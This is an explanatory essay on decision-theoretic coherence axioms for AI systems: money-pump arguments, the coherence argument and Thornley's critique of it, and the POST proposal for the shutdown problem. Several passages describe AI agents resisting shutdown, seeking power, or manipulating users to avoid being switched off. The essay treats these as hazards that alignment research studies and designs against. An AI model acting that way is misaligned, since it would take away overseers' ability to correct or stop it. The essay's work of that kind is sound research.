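# Should an AI system's coherence requirements be fixed, learned or chosen?

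## What a coherence requirement is, and how a system can come to have one

A coherence requirement is a condition on how an agent's preferences, probabilities or choices fit together, whatever the preferences are for. The best-known one rules out circles, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Decision theory, the study of how agents choose and how they ought to choose, has produced many such conditions since the 1920s, and economists have mostly used them as assumptions about people. Designers of an AI system, by contrast, have some control over whether the system meets the conditions. They can build one in as an axiom, so that behaviour that violates it is never considered (a fixed requirement). They can leave it to training, in which case the system may pick up a regularity from its data and follow it most of the time (a learned requirement). Or they can judge the condition on its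 merits, adopting it where it helps and dropping it where it does not (a chosen requirement).

Coherence requires only that an agent be internally consistent, so whether a system should be coherent is a separate question from what it should want. Sunehag and Hutter (2011) use "rational" in this sense in *Axioms for Rational Reinforcement Learning*, as did the founders of the modern theory of choice. A machine that ranks outcomes by the number of paperclips in them can be perfectly coherent, and so can one that ranks them by its user's bank balance.

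### Preferences, choices and probabilities

A preference relation compares options two at a time. X ≿ Y means that the agent ranks X at least as high as Y. The agent strictly prefers X to Y, written X ≻ Y, when X ≿ Y holds and Y ≿ X does not. It is indifferent, written X ~ Y, when both hold. When neither holds, the agent has what Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, calls a preferential gap. A single comparison doesn't distinguish indifference from a gap, since the agent favours neither option in either case. Improving X slightly can distinguish them, because an indifferent agent will then prefer X, while an agent with a gap may still have no preference.

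A choice function describes an agent's behaviour, not its attitudes. For each menu M of options, c(M) is the option, or set of options, that the agent would take from M. Conditions can apply directly to this function. Under the weak axiom of revealed preference, for example, an agent that chooses x from a menu containing y never chooses y from any menu containing x. *Choice via AI* (2026) uses this axiom as the traditional economic test of a rational agent. A diner violates it by ordering chicken when the options are chicken and fish, but fish when steak is also available.

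*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) uses a weaker condition, path independence, as its minimal requirement: c(M ∪ N) = c(c(M) ∪ N). Its running example is a cook looking for the best risotto. If she narrows half her recipes, M, to a shortlist, c(M), and then compares the shortlist with the other half, N, she should make the same choice as if she had compared all the recipes at once.

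The third object is a probability assignment, which gives each event E a number P(E) that measures how confident the agent is that E will happen.

It is not obvious what a preference is when the agent is software. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (2026) allows several readings, such as that an AI system's preferences could be whatever training has reinforced, or just a compact description of its stable choices. Thornley's *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025) defines preferences by behaviour, so that an agent prefers X to Y if it would always choose X, and lacks a preference if it would choose between them at random.

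The definition of preference affects what a coherence requirement demands. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) points out that if a preference is just a disposition to choose, an agent that has to choose something will automatically have a preference or be indifferent between any two options. This isn't automatic on Thornley's definition. An agent has a gap between X and Y if it picks at random between them, and still picks at random when Y is replaced by a version that it prefers to Y.

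### The standard axioms

The standard set of four conditions on preferences goes back to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), which evaluates language models against all four, calls them "structural consistency conditions". The preferences are between lotteries. A lottery is a list of probabilities (p₁, …, pₙ) over outcomes, where each pᵢ ≥ 0 and the probabilities sum to 1. A sure outcome is a lottery that gives one outcome probability 1. The lottery pX + (1−p)Z yields X with probability p and Z otherwise.

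Completeness requires that for any X and Y, X ≿ Y or Y ≿ X, or both. An investor comparing similar portfolios can meet this condition without much trouble. It is much less clear that anyone must be able to rank two more people learning to read against two more people living to sixty, an example the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses to question the condition. Many philosophers hold that rationality governs the judgements a person has but does not require her to have one about every pair. Most decision theorists, following Richard Jeffrey, require only that the gaps could be filled without breaking any other condition.

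Transitivity is the condition that if X ≿ Y and Y ≿ Z, then X ≿ Z. Suppose a buyer compares the first car with the second on speed, the second with the third on safety, and the first with the third on looks. She can easily end up preferring the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. Larry Temkin has argued that shifting the salient feature in this way may be legitimate. John Broome answers that the desirability of a fully described car should not depend on which car it is compared with, and that if the comparison changes something about the car, the description should include the change. The money pump is a practical argument for transitivity, in which a trader charges the buyer a fee to swap cars until she is back with the one she started with.

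Independence is the condition that if X ≿ Y, then pX + (1−p)Z ≿ pY + (1−p)Z for every Z and every probability p. Someone who likes tea at least as much as coffee should like a coin toss between tea and juice at least as much as a coin toss between coffee and juice, since the juice is common to both. Many people violate this condition in an example that the French economist Maurice Allais devised in the 1950s. In one version, someone draws one of a hundred tickets. The safe option pays $2,400 on every ticket. The risky option pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34 and $2,400 on the rest. Most people take the safe option. In a second choice, tickets 35 to 100 pay nothing under either option, and the other tickets pay the same as before. Many of the same people switch to the risky option, although both options changed in the same way. They usually explain that ending up with nothing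 is worse when they could have had $2,400 for certain. Whether that is a mistake or a sensible reason is still disputed.

Continuity is the condition that if X ≿ Y ≿ Z, some probability p makes pX + (1−p)Z ~ Y. If a traveller ranks Cardiff above Bangkok and Bangkok above Amsterdam, continuity guarantees that some gamble between Cardiff and Amsterdam is exactly as good to her as Bangkok for certain. If that gamble has a 3/4 chance of Cardiff, then on a scale with Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, Bangkok is at 3/4·1 + 1/4·0 = 3/4. Even people who object that no chance of death, however small, is worth $10 will cross a street to pick up a $10 note, which carries a small chance of death.

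An agent satisfies all four axioms exactly when it can be described as maximising expected utility. Theorists call a result like this a representation theorem.

Probabilistic coherence requires that P(E) ≥ 0 for every event, that P(E) = 1 when E is certain, and that P(E or F) = P(E) + P(F) when E and F cannot both happen. It follows that P(E) + P(not E) = 1. Suppose a forecaster assigns a probability of 0.51 to rain tomorrow and 0.51 to no rain. If she will pay for bets in proportion to her confidence, she will pay 51 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains and 51 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it does not. She will spend $1.02 and get back exactly $1, whether or not it rains. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* uses these figures to illustrate a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens.

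Some conditions on an agent's choices imply probabilistic coherence. Sunehag and Hutter consider an agent that accepts or rejects contracts, each of which pays some amount, positive or negative, in each possible event. The agent must have a verdict on every contract, find a contract acceptable exactly when it finds the reverse contract rejectable, and find any combination of acceptable contracts acceptable. It must also accept any contract that never pays a negative amount and reject any that always does. They prove from these conditions alone that there are numbers pᵢ ≥ 0, one for each event and unique if they must sum to 1, such that the agent accepts every contract with a positive expected value and rejects every contract with a negative one. The agent need not calculate with probabilities or store them.

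### Axioms as a matter of design

Leonard Savage's 1954 theory extended the package to cases without given probabilities. He allowed two readings of such axioms, which *On rereading Savage* (2021) sets out. On the descriptive reading, axioms are good to the extent that they predict what people do. On the normative reading, they guide people much as logic does, in that anyone who accepts the premises should accept what follows. Thornley adds a third branch, constructive decision theory, which concerns how we want artificial agents to behave and how we can create agents that behave that way. The idea has precursors. Sunehag and Hutter remarked that Savage's theory failed as a description of human behaviour and does better as a normative theory or a design principle for AI. Naudé, an economist writing about expected utility in AI, quotes nearly the same two questions from Oesterheld (2021),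 namely which decision theory we want an AI to follow and how we can implement it.

The third branch changes what counts against an axiom. It counts against a descriptive axiom if people do not behave accordingly, and against a normative one if a reasonable person can reject it. It counts against a constructive axiom if nobody can train a system to satisfy it, or if systems that satisfy it are worse to have around. Thornley says it matters little whether the agents we construct count as irrational in the philosopher's sense. He favours simple formal conditions because, he argues, they are easier to instil. A condition such as "always do what we want" inherits all the complexity of human wants, whereas a behavioural version of transitivity requires only that an agent that reliably chooses X over Y and Y over Z also reliably chooses X over Z.

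His own application is the shutdown problem, the task of building an agent that pursues goals competently and still lets people switch it off. In the 2024 paper he proves that agents meeting a few innocuous-looking conditions will often try to control the off switch. He then proposes to ask of each condition whether developers could train a useful agent to violate it, and whether the violation would help. At first he found no condition for which both answers were clearly yes, but by 2025 he had settled on dropping completeness. A designer who works like this is treating the axioms as chosen requirements, though Thornley does not use the word "chosen".

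### The difference in symbols

There is no standard notation for the contrast between a fixed and a chosen requirement, but a little optimisation theory is enough to write it down. A policy π is a complete rule for what the system does in each situation. Let V(π) be the value of that policy to the designer, let C be a set of axioms, and let Π(C) be the policies that satisfy every axiom in C. With a fixed requirement, the designer's problem is:

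maximise V(π) over all π in Π(C).

Here C is exogenous. It comes from outside the problem, and nothing inside the problem can change it. With a chosen requirement, C is itself the decision variable:

maximise V(π_C) − k(C) over the available sets C, including the empty set.

In this second problem, π_C is the policy that development produces when its search is restricted to Π(C), and k(C) is the cost of imposing C. Neither line represents a learned requirement. In that case, training produces some policy π, and C is used only afterwards, to describe how close π comes to lying in Π(C).

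Suppose a coherent policy is worth 8 and an incoherent one is worth 10, perhaps because it adapts better to context. The incoherent policy loses 20 if somebody exploits its incoherence, which happens with probability q, so its expected value is 10 − 20q. This falls below 8 when q is greater than 0.1. A fixed coherence axiom excludes the incoherent policy at every q, while a chosen requirement excludes it only when q is greater than 0.1, assuming that imposing the requirement has no drawbacks of its own.

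| Probability of exploitation q | Value with no axiom | Value with a fixed axiom | Value with a chosen axiom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 8 | 10 |
| 0.05 | 9 | 8 | 9 |
| 0.1 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 0.3 | 4 | 8 | 8 |

At a cost of k the threshold moves to (2 + k)/20, so a cost of 1 raises it from 0.1 to 0.15.

The column with no axiom assumes that development doesn't simply pick the policy with the highest V. A designer who knew q and could choose the better policy directly would never need an axiom. In general, the best member of Π(C) cannot beat the best member of a larger set that contains it, so an axiom can raise the value of the result only if development selects for something other than V. Suppose the training process in the example scores the policies at 10 and 8 because nobody exploits anything during training. Without an axiom, it selects the incoherent policy even when q is 0.3, and in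 that case the axiom raises the value by 4. The case for imposing coherence therefore depends partly on how far designers trust their own selection process, and a designer with a very good one has less use for axioms.

### Source, enforcement and revision

The words "fixed", "learned" and "chosen" can be confusing because they mix up where a requirement comes from, how strictly it is enforced, and whether it can be changed later. For example, an axiom that designers pick once and build in is chosen by them and fixed for the system, and a regularity learned from data can still be revised in the next round of training.

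A coherence requirement can come from the designers, from data, from the people the system affects, from the system itself, or from several of these together. Benavoli and colleagues fix path independence in their model of the human user, then let a robot learn her tastes from eight, and later thirty, comparisons between risottos with different amounts of butter. The assumed coherence lets the robot predict her choices between amounts it has never seen her compare. Designers can also fix part of a set of requirements and leave the rest open. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (2025) models human decisions with five axioms. It treats three as prescriptive and the other two as true of only some decisions, even within one person.

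An AI system can learn coherence from data without anyone specifying it. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* cites 2025 work in which larger AI models made more transitive pairwise choices. Experience has a less consistent effect on people. In the experiment behind *Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis* (2024), subjects faced the same decision problems over five rounds. The share who violated independence fell from 32% to 25%, a drop of borderline statistical significance. The share who paid to avoid making a choice, which is a failure of decisiveness, stayed at 15% to 16%.

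If a system's coherence requirements are to come from people, someone has to specify which people. *Risk imposition by artificial agents* distinguishes systems that act as proxies for individual users from those that act as proxies for designers, distributors or regulators. Users and regulators may well want different axioms, particularly about risk.

Enforcement ranges from outright exclusion, to a penalty during training, to an occasional check afterward. A weak penalty can have no effect. In the two-policy example, the incoherent policy scores 2 points higher in training, so training still selects it if the penalty is under 2 points.

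The same example can be used to calculate the value of being free to revise. Suppose the designer thinks q is either 0.02 or 0.3, with equal chances. If she must decide once and for all, the incoherent policy is worth 6.8 on average, so she imposes the axiom and gets 8. If she can find out q first, she gets 9.6 when q is 0.02 and 8 when it is 0.3, an average of 8.8, so the option to revise is worth 0.8 to her. This calculation leaves out the possibility that someone later drops the axiom for a bad reason, which is the main thing a fixed requirement guards against.

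An experiment with human subjects shows that the three matters can diverge. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, asked people which rules they wanted their choices between lotteries to follow. The rules included six standard axioms, such as transitivity and independence, and six deliberately unattractive opposites. The subjects were the source of the requirements, and enforcement was strict. If a subject accepted transitivity and chose A over B and B over C, the experimenters could use the rule to choose A over C for her, with real money at stake. Subjects accepted the standard axioms about 85% of the time and the opposites about 10% of the time. When they later chose for themselves, those who had wanted an axiom broke it about as often as those who had not. The experimenters then showed them the conflict and let them revise the choice or the axiom. In 47% of violations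 subjects changed the choice to fit the axiom, in 13% they gave up the axiom, and in just over a third they left the contradiction in place.

Nielsen and Rehbeck's reading of the 47% as people correcting mistakes now looks too broad. In *Reconsidering mistakes*, Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) reanalysed the data axiom by axiom. They found that subjects were more inclined to repair violations of a standard axiom than of its opposite only for transitivity and for the condition that removing an unchosen option should not change the choice. They found no robust effect for independence or the other three axioms. Their new experiment with 451 people tested only the condition about unchosen options, and confirmed the original pattern with smaller effects. They suspect that people fail to spot violations of the more complicated axioms even when someone points them out. *Axiom Preferences and Choice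 Mistakes under Risk* (2026) reports the further criticism that setting sensible axioms beside nonsensical ones may have made the sensible ones look better than they would alone. The finding that wanting an axiom did not predict keeping to it held up in the reanalysis. Designers who let users, or a system, choose the requirements would have to check separately whether the system then meets them.

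## What fixing the axioms guarantees

Together, the four standard axioms imply that a single scale of value accounts for everything the agent chooses. A designer who fixes all four can use that scale to predict what the agent will do in untested cases. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that the axioms imply such a scale for lotteries with known probabilities.

### The two theorems

Consider lotteries with finitely many possible outcomes, and let X(o) be the probability that lottery X gives to outcome o. An agent's preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity if and only if there is a function u, which assigns a real number to each outcome, such that for all lotteries X and Y:

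X ≿ Y exactly when Σ X(o)·u(o) ≥ Σ Y(o)·u(o).

The theorem requires a strict form of independence: if X ≻ Y, then pX + (1−p)Z ≻ pY + (1−p)Z for every Z and every p strictly between 0 and 1. If the axiom used ≿ instead of ≻, an agent could satisfy it while ranking one sure outcome above everything else and being indifferent between all other lotteries, even though such an agent doesn't maximize the expected value of any utility function. The matching form of continuity requires that if X ≻ Y ≻ Z, some gamble between X and Z, with a nonzero chance of each, is better than Y, and another is worse.

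An agent that ranks lotteries by expected utility satisfies the axioms. Expected utilities are numbers, so any two of them are comparable and their order is transitive. Mixing the same share of Z into two lotteries shrinks the difference between their expected utilities but does not reverse it, which gives independence. If the agent prefers X to Y, a gamble that is almost certain to yield X has nearly the expected utility of X, so the agent still prefers it to Y, which gives continuity.

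The other direction takes more work, because the utility function has to come from the preferences. The designer assigns the agent's best outcome a utility of 1 and its worst a utility of 0. For any outcome o in between, the axioms guarantee a probability p at which the agent is indifferent between getting o for certain and a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. The utility u(o) is defined as p. Independence then lets the designer replace each outcome in a lottery with its equivalent gamble. This reduces the lottery to a single gamble between the best and worst outcomes, and the probability of the best outcome is the lottery's expected utility.

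Fixing the axioms lets a designer predict choices between gambles from a few measurements. Suppose the traveller, whose utilities are 0 for Amsterdam, 3/4 for Bangkok and 1 for Cardiff, has to choose between an 80% chance of Bangkok and a 65% chance of Cardiff, with Amsterdam otherwise. The expected utilities are 0.8·3/4 = 0.6 and 0.65, so she will take the chance of Cardiff, though nobody has asked her about either gamble. With n outcomes and a known best and worst, n − 2 measurements like the one for Bangkok are enough to predict her choice between any two lotteries, apart from ties. Completeness and transitivity alone would give a ranking of the three cities, but her choices between gambles couldn't be worked out from it.

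The "only if" matters to designers too, because no utility function describes an agent that breaks even one axiom. Suppose a system refuses every gamble with any chance of catastrophe, however large the benefit. Its designers might want this, but it violates continuity, so no assignment of real numbers to outcomes will reproduce the system's choices.

In Savage's theorem, an agent chooses between acts, each with an outcome in every possible state of the world. If its preferences between acts satisfy his axioms, it ranks the acts by expected utility, and its preferences determine both the utilities and the probabilities, so the probabilities don't have to be supplied. For example, an agent that would rather win a prize if it rains than win the same prize if it stays dry treats rain as more likely than not. The axioms are demanding, and people who prefer known odds to unknown ones violate them.

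### How a cycle costs money

Neither theorem gives an agent a reason to satisfy the axioms. The usual reason is that an agent that violates them can face a sure loss. The standard example is a cycle of preferences. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) describes a coffee drinker who can't taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, but can taste the difference between one and three. She prefers three lumps to one, but when she can't taste a difference, she prefers less sugar. If A, B and C are cups with one, two and three lumps, she prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

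Suppose she has cup A, and a trader charges one cent for each swap. She pays a cent to swap A for C, another to swap C for B, and a third to swap B for A. She now has the cup she started with and is three cents poorer, and the trader can start again. Each of her preferences has to be strong enough that she will pay a cent to act on it. For instance, she has to prefer A less three cents to B less two cents. Gustafsson assumes that an agent with a strict preference will always pay at least some small amount to act on it. Otherwise an agent could avoid the loss by never being willing to pay for anything.

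If the coffee drinker knows the whole sequence in advance, she can avoid the loss. She can see that she would accept the last swap, so accepting the one before it would leave her with A less three cents. She prefers C less one cent, so she will stop after the first swap, with something she prefers to A. Gustafsson agrees that this defeats the standard money pump, since losing to a trader who knows more than you do needn't be a sign of irrationality. He therefore rearranges the offers. The trader first offers to leave if she pays him one cent. If she refuses, he offers a free swap of A for B, and if she refuses that, a free swap of A for C.

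| Offer | Result if she accepts | Result if she refuses | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay one cent to end the trading | A less one cent | B, because she would accept the next offer | Accept |
| Swap A for B | B | C, because she would accept the next offer | Accept |
| Swap A for C | C | A | Accept |

She pays the cent because she looks ahead, although she could have kept A for nothing by refusing all three offers. Gustafsson extends the sequence to cycles of any length, and to losses of more than $1,000,000 if small changes in wealth do not change her preferences. None of these results requires her preferences to be complete.

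It does assume what he calls decision-tree separability, the principle that the rational choice at any point depends only on the options still reachable. Without this principle, the coffee drinker could resolve at the start to refuse everything. But she would then have to turn down C at the end while holding A, even though she prefers C to A. Because her strict preferences form a cycle, she can avoid the loss only by acting against one of them.

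### The coherence argument

Steve Omohundro, in 2007, and later Eliezer Yudkowsky used this kind of reasoning to make a prediction about AI. Yudkowsky's main statement of it is Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*. He starts by asking why expected utility should be the best way to make decisions in every circumstance, since its popularity among academics gives an AI no reason to care about it. He answers that an agent whose behaviour does not fit expected utility must somewhere be harming itself by its own standards.

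The argument uses the idea of a dominated strategy, which is one that is worse than some available alternative in a respect the agent cares about and better in none. It has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Any agent that cannot be described as maximising expected utility will, in some situation, pursue a dominated strategy.
2. Sufficiently capable artificial agents will not pursue dominated strategies.
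3. So sufficiently capable artificial agents can be described as maximising expected utility.

If this is right, a capable system will end up satisfying the axioms whether or not anyone imposes them, so designers have little to decide. Fixing the axioms early would do no harm, and leaving one out would make only a temporary difference. Many writers on AI safety add that such a system is likely to acquire resources and resist being shut down, whatever its goal.

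### Whether violations lead to sure losses

Thornley, writing as EJT in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), argues that none of the theorems people cite for the first premise establishes it, though the theorems themselves are true.

| Theorem | What it proves | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern, Savage, Bolker–Jeffrey | Preferences that satisfy certain axioms have an expected-utility representation | Any link between violating the axioms and losing something |
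| Dutch book theorems | Incoherent probabilities expose an agent to a set of bets that loses for certain | Any constraint on preferences |
| Cox's theorem | Degrees of belief that satisfy certain conditions behave like probabilities | Any constraint on preferences, and any loss |
| Complete class theorem | A policy is undominated exactly when it maximises expected utility for some probabilities that rule nothing out | A reason for preferences to be complete and transitive, which it assumes |

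The complete class theorem comes closest to showing that an agent must maximize expected utility to avoid dominated policies, but it doesn't apply to an agent with incomplete preferences. Omohundro claimed to derive expected utility from the absence of vulnerabilities alone, but according to Thornley, the derivation overlooks the completeness and continuity axioms.

Several readers who commented on the post objected to its title. They use "coherence theorem" for any proof that an agent that follows certain principles must have a certain property, which clearly includes von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. One compared the title to announcing that there are no impossibility theorems about voting because real elections may not meet their assumptions. Thornley replied that people can use the term as they like, but theorems in this looser sense do not support the first premise. Another complaint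 was that he had attacked a claim nobody holds, because an extremely powerful AI could easily violate the axioms in some trivial matter that never comes up. He answered that he had denied only a weaker claim, that every agent without an expected-utility representation would pursue a dominated strategy in at least one possible situation.

His counterexample is an agent with incomplete preferences that never picks an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. If its strict preferences are transitive and it knows what offers are coming, this policy protects it from every money pump for completeness. The policy also never requires the agent to act against a preference, which is the crucial difference from the coffee drinker. One commenter said that such an agent needs memory, which it might put to better use, and that a sheep cannot protect itself from a wolf by turning down an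 offer. These are reasonable doubts about how well the policy would work in practice, but they don't show that a theorem rules the agent out.

A more searching reply concerned what counts as a preference. An agent that acts consistently with its past choices may come to look as though its preferences were complete, and a commenter named Lucius argued that decision theory is only about outward behaviour. Thornley granted that the agent would have to act as if its preferences were complete after a wide enough variety of choices, though this might take a very long time or never happen. He also described an agent that pays to swap vanilla for strawberry, strawberry for chocolate, and chocolate for vanilla. If the agent cares about flavours, it is wasting money and would presumably stop if it were capable, but if it cares about sequences of trades, it may be getting exactly what it wants. An observer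 can't predict whether it will stop without making an assumption about what it cares about.

Without a theorem, the first premise has to rest on money-pump arguments for each axiom, and Gustafsson gives the most complete set. He claims to have compelling ones for completeness, transitivity and independence. For continuity he finds only an argument that is almost a money pump. An agent that violates continuity may pay a cent to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of some outcome, and the same cent to avoid a one-in-a-billion chance. That may be unwise, but the agent lowers its risk in return, so it does not lose for certain.

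His argument for transitivity turns other violations into cycles. Suppose the coffee drinker now cares only about taste, so she is indifferent between A and B and between B and C, but still prefers C to A. She prefers C less two cents to A, as long as the better taste is worth more than two cents to her. Because a cent is enough to break a tie, she also prefers A to B less one cent, and B less one cent to C less two cents. The trader can exploit this cycle of strict preferences as before. If she had preferential gaps instead of the two ties, a cent might not break them, and the argument would fail.

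Violating independence can lead to losses because an agent's view of a gamble may change once part of it has been settled. Gustafsson's example is someone who prefers $1 million for certain to an even chance of $3 million, but also prefers a 1/3 chance of $3 million to a 2/3 chance of $1 million. Suppose she holds a ticket that pays $1 million if some event with probability 2/3 occurs. She pays $10 to exchange it for one that gives her an even chance of $3 million if the event occurs. If it occurs, she pays another $10 to change back. She is then $20 worse off than if she had kept the original ticket, or $10 worse off if the event doesn't occur. As with cycles, someone who looks ahead can avoid this simple version by refusing the first exchange, so the full argument needs a different set of offers.

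Gustafsson and Thornley disagree most directly over completeness. Gustafsson holds that an option an agent has turned down is a sunk cost, so it cannot affect what the agent should rationally do next. Thornley points out that the coherence argument is a prediction, so it needs the claim that capable agents will in fact ignore what they have turned down. Nothing obvious stops an agent from taking its past choices into account when doing so protects it. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) go further and treat the success of policies that consider past choices as a reason to doubt that rationality requires separability.

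Thornley's objection succeeds against the first premise as stated. The argument against cycles is much stronger than the others, because it doesn't depend on completeness and because a cyclic agent can protect itself only by overriding its own preferences. A designer therefore has a good reason to rule out cycles, but that reason doesn't extend to all four axioms.

### Whether capable agents will avoid sure losses

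The philosopher Adam Bales argues that we shouldn't accept the second premise just because an agent that keeps giving things away for nothing is not very capable. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues adopt his conclusion that behaving as an expected-utility maximiser can have drawbacks and brings only limited benefits.

Fixing the axioms has limited benefits because money pumps need unusual conditions. A trader has to know the agent's preferences, want to exploit them, and have the right goods to offer. Someone who wants to take advantage of an AI system can usually lie to it, threaten it, or use information it lacks, and these methods work just as well on an agent that satisfies every axiom. Fixing the axioms also takes effort that the developers or the system could have used for something else. An agent with cyclic preferences that designs a transitive successor has to leave out one of its own preferences,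 and the successor may then pay for an outcome that the original agent likes less.

Satisfying the axioms can also require a lot of computation. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a 2022 result by Camara, who showed that for some simple classes of utility function, an agent can compute choices that satisfy the axioms in a time that grows manageably with the size of the problem, but that for a large class of others it can't. An agent with one of these other functions can either maximise it approximately and violate the axioms, or satisfy the axioms and give up even on approximately maximising its utility function. Requiring exact coherence could therefore make a system worse at its task.

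Gustafsson would regard most of this as irrelevant. He holds that whether someone is rational can't depend on which situations she happens to face, so a money pump counts against her preferences even if she will never encounter one. That is a defensible view of rationality, but designers have to consider how likely exploitation is. In the earlier example of the two policies, whether the coherence axiom was worth having depended on q, the probability of exploitation.

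Some people doubt that training produces expected-utility maximisers. In the forum post *Contra "Strong Coherence"*, DragonGod argues that neither animals nor trained neural networks behave as if they had a single fixed utility function, and that their values are better understood as influences that apply in particular contexts. DragonGod calls this low-confidence speculation. One commenter thought that agents would tend to resolve conflicts between the things they care about most without becoming maximisers in every respect. Another pointed out that agents with changeable values might still build maximisers, as people might. No experiment in the exchange settles the question. The 2025 finding that larger models make more transitive choices suggests that coherence can increase with capability, but not that it becomes complete.

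A weaker version of the premise is easier to defend. Developers will probably fix an inconsistency that repeatedly costs them money, and a capable agent may fix it for them. This gives some reason to expect coherence in situations the system often faces, especially when others can profit from its mistakes, but much less reason to expect it elsewhere.

### Why coherence leaves the content open

Even if capable agents did maximise expected utility, it would be hard to predict what they would do. The axioms allow any utility function over the outcomes, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that some utility function fits even an "agent" that does nothing. Any system maximises expected utility under a function that assigns 1 to the history in which it performs exactly the actions it actually performs, and 0 to every other history.

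Under the same treatment, the coffee drinker's trades no longer count as losses. Suppose each outcome is a cup of coffee at a particular stage of the trading. She can then give a utility of 0 to holding A at the start, 1 to holding C after one swap, 2 to holding B after two and 3 to holding A after three, with the payments included. Every swap increases her utility, and there is no cycle because A at the start and A at the end are different outcomes. An observer who can describe outcomes as finely as they like can explain away any apparent violation of transitivity this way.

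To limit how finely outcomes can be distinguished, Gustafsson proposes that two outcomes count as the same if and only if rationality requires an agent to be indifferent between them. In one of his examples, a person prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, visiting Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. These preferences look cyclic, but staying at home may be cowardly when the alternative is mountaineering and not when the alternative is Rome. If one may reasonably care about cowardice, staying at home is two different outcomes and there is no cycle. The coffee drinker cannot use this defence if rationality requires her to be indifferent to whether a cup of coffee came first or last.

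The axioms become informative again once someone limits which differences between outcomes an agent may care about. That limit is a decision about the content of preferences, and the axioms do not supply it. Designers who fix the axioms therefore also need to fix a list of outcomes. A delivery robot that goes from depot A to depot B and back may be wasting fuel or following a patrol route, and its designers can call this incoherent only if they have said whether the route matters.

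Predictions about dangerous behaviour need further assumptions of the same sort. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues explain that the results showing that expected-utility maximisers seek power or avoid shutdown hold for particular ranges of utility functions. To predict whether a given system will behave this way, one has to find out what its training is likely to have made it value. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest looking at how developers build and train such systems, what is economically competitive, and what the systems can feasibly compute.

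### The guarantee for one system

Suppose designers have fixed a list of outcomes, and a system satisfies all four axioms over it and prefers more money to less. No trader can then use a money pump on it. The system accepts a swap only if the swap does not lower its expected utility, so it could go from A to A less three cents only if it valued A less three cents at least as much as A, which it does not. Gustafsson argues that this protection extends even to an infinite series of offers, provided the agent uses foresight.

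Fixing the axioms does not protect an agent from losses caused by mistakes about the world. Thornley describes an agent that turns down A because it expects a better option at the next step. But the only options there are a slightly worse version of A and an even worse one. The agent takes the slightly worse version and ends up with less than it could have had, though there is nothing wrong with its preferences. An expected-utility maximiser with false beliefs can lose this way repeatedly.

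Fixing fewer axioms gives a weaker guarantee. If a system's strict preferences contain no cycles, it can always choose from a finite menu without taking an option it ranks below another on the menu. But several options may meet this condition, leaving the designer no way to predict which one the system will take.

A complete ranking removes most of that uncertainty, but it also has to include outcomes the designers gave little thought to. A warehouse system with complete preferences over everything that might happen in the building ranks a worker's broken wrist against one late shipment, and against any larger number of them. The four axioms require the system to rank these outcomes, but any rate of exchange between injuries and late shipments that a utility function can express satisfies them.

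## Leaving an axiom out by design, and whether it stays out

Completeness is the most fully developed example of a requirement that designers choose to drop. It requires a system to rank every pair of options, including shutting down today and shutting down next week, and some designers would rather the system had no ranking between those two. Thornley proposes training agents this way, and researchers have begun to test the idea on language models.

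### How a missing preference differs from a tie

Thornley illustrates a missing preference with three days at an ice cream shop. On Monday he picks at random between pistachio and mint. On Tuesday the shop has chocolate chips, and he picks at random between pistachio and mint with chips. On Wednesday the pistachio has run out, and he reliably takes mint with chips over plain mint. If he had been indifferent on Monday, he would have reliably taken mint with chips on Tuesday. No utility function describes his preferences, because it would have to assign pistachio the same number as both plain mint and mint with chips, while assigning mint with chips a higher number than plain mint.

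The small-improvement test distinguishes a preferential gap from indifference. To show a gap, a tester needs to find only one improvement to an option that leaves the choice random. To show indifference, she would have to establish that every improvement or worsening of either option makes the choice reliable, which is much harder.

The ice cream gap can be closed, since Thornley would take the pistachio if the mint came with raisins. But he wants his agents to have gaps that no improvement or worsening, however large, can close.

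The test also assumes that varied choices reflect the options themselves. An agent that always takes the first option on a list will seem to choose at random if the tester shuffles the list between trials.

### Preferences only between runs of equal length

Denying capable agents the means to resist shutdown would be difficult and costly, so Thornley looks for preferences that would leave them without a motive to resist. Complete preferences make this hard. Suppose an agent that wants paperclips is exactly indifferent between a short run and a long one. Adding one paperclip to the long run gives the agent a reason to resist shutdown, while adding one to the short run instead gives it a reason to seek shutdown, perhaps by misbehaving. The agent is neutral only when the two runs are exactly tied, which will rarely happen if its preferences are detailed.

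Thornley wants training to replace the tie with a gap. A trajectory is one possible life of the agent, and its length is the number of steps before shutdown. Under Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST), the agent has preferences between many pairs of trajectories of the same length and none between any two of different lengths. The paperclip agent prefers making five paperclips in a day to making four, but has no preference between making four in a day and a million in a year.

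POST is a simple condition because it can be defined without reference to what people want. Training an agent to dislike resisting shutdown is harder, since what counts as resisting depends on human judgement. For example, avoiding shutdown by manipulating the user counts, but avoiding it by doing good work doesn't. Thornley offers POST as a third line of defence that should hold even if the agent cares only about paperclips.

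An agent without a preference picks at random, which suggests that it might choose at random whether to resist shutdown. Thornley replies that an agent acting in the wider world never chooses between options that each guarantee a particular run length. Resisting might give it a 99% chance of a long run and allowing shutdown only a 1% chance, but a long or a short run is possible either way. POST alone covers only trajectories, so he needs further conditions to extend it to lotteries like these.

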